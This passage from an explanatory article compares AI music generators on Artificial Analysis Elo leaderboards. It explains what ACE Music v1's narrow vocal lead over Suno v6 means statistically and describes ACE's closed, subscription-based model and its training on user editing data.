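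In November, ACE Music v1 entered Artificial Analysis's vocal ranking in first place, with 1,160 points against 1,144 for Suno v6. Suno v6 still led the instrumental ranking with 1,148, according to *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

The points are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns blind votes into scores much as the Bradley–Terry method does, but on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points corresponds to this chance of winning:

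P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 16-point difference, P is 52.3%, so listeners would choose ACE's song over Suno's in about 52 of 100 comparisons. By the same formula, the benefit of a written score in the YuE2 test corresponds to about 51 points.

The lead is also within the margin of error, so the two systems are best regarded as tied for vocals. In early November, just before ACE Music v1 joined the list, Artificial Analysis gave Suno v6 a 95% interval of 1,126 to 1,162, based on 3,037 samples. ACE's 1,160 falls inside it. If ACE's rating has the same 18-point margin and the errors are independent, its true lead could be from about −9 to 41 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 49% to 56%. DoNews likewise calls the lead small and partly a matter of chance.

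Both are well ahead of MiniMax Music 3.0, the open-weights model in the ranking, whose score is fixed at 1,000 as the reference point. Going by the scores, listeners would choose ACE Music v1 over MiniMax's model about 72% of the time. ACE-Step 1.5 isn't in the ranking, but it scored below MiniMax's model on SongBench in the YuE2 study.

Ratings from different lists can't be compared directly. StepAudio 3 Music scored 1,105 on an earlier, preliminary version of the vocal ranking, behind Suno v5.5 and Mureka. In September it ranked fifth for instrumental music, with 1,113 points on a list where Artificial Analysis used Google's Lyria 2 as the reference.

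### A closed model from an open-model company

ACE offers ACE Music v1 through a website. Free users can make up to ten songs a day. A subscription of $9.90 a month lets users make up to 500 songs, download them and use them commercially. The company does not appear to have released the model's weights or announced an open successor to ACE-Step 1.5.

ACE has commercial reasons to keep its newest model to itself. *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reports that ACE has 100,000 paying users, revenue of $2 million a month and nearly $40 million in new funding. With users' permission, ACE also records how musicians work in ACE Studio, including which generated passages they keep, delete or change. It trains its models on about 3 million such records and 500,000 pairs in which a user preferred one result to another, which gives it an advantage that outside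 developers can't reproduce from a published paper.

硅星人 also reports that the company's in-house model, which it calls ACEx, generates a four-minute song in about 30 seconds on an Nvidia A100. ACE-Step 1.5 turbo takes about one second, although that time probably excludes the planner. If ACEx is the model behind ACE Music v1, the company has given up much of ACE-Step's speed for better songs, and few home computers could run the new model as quickly as an A100 even if its weights were public.
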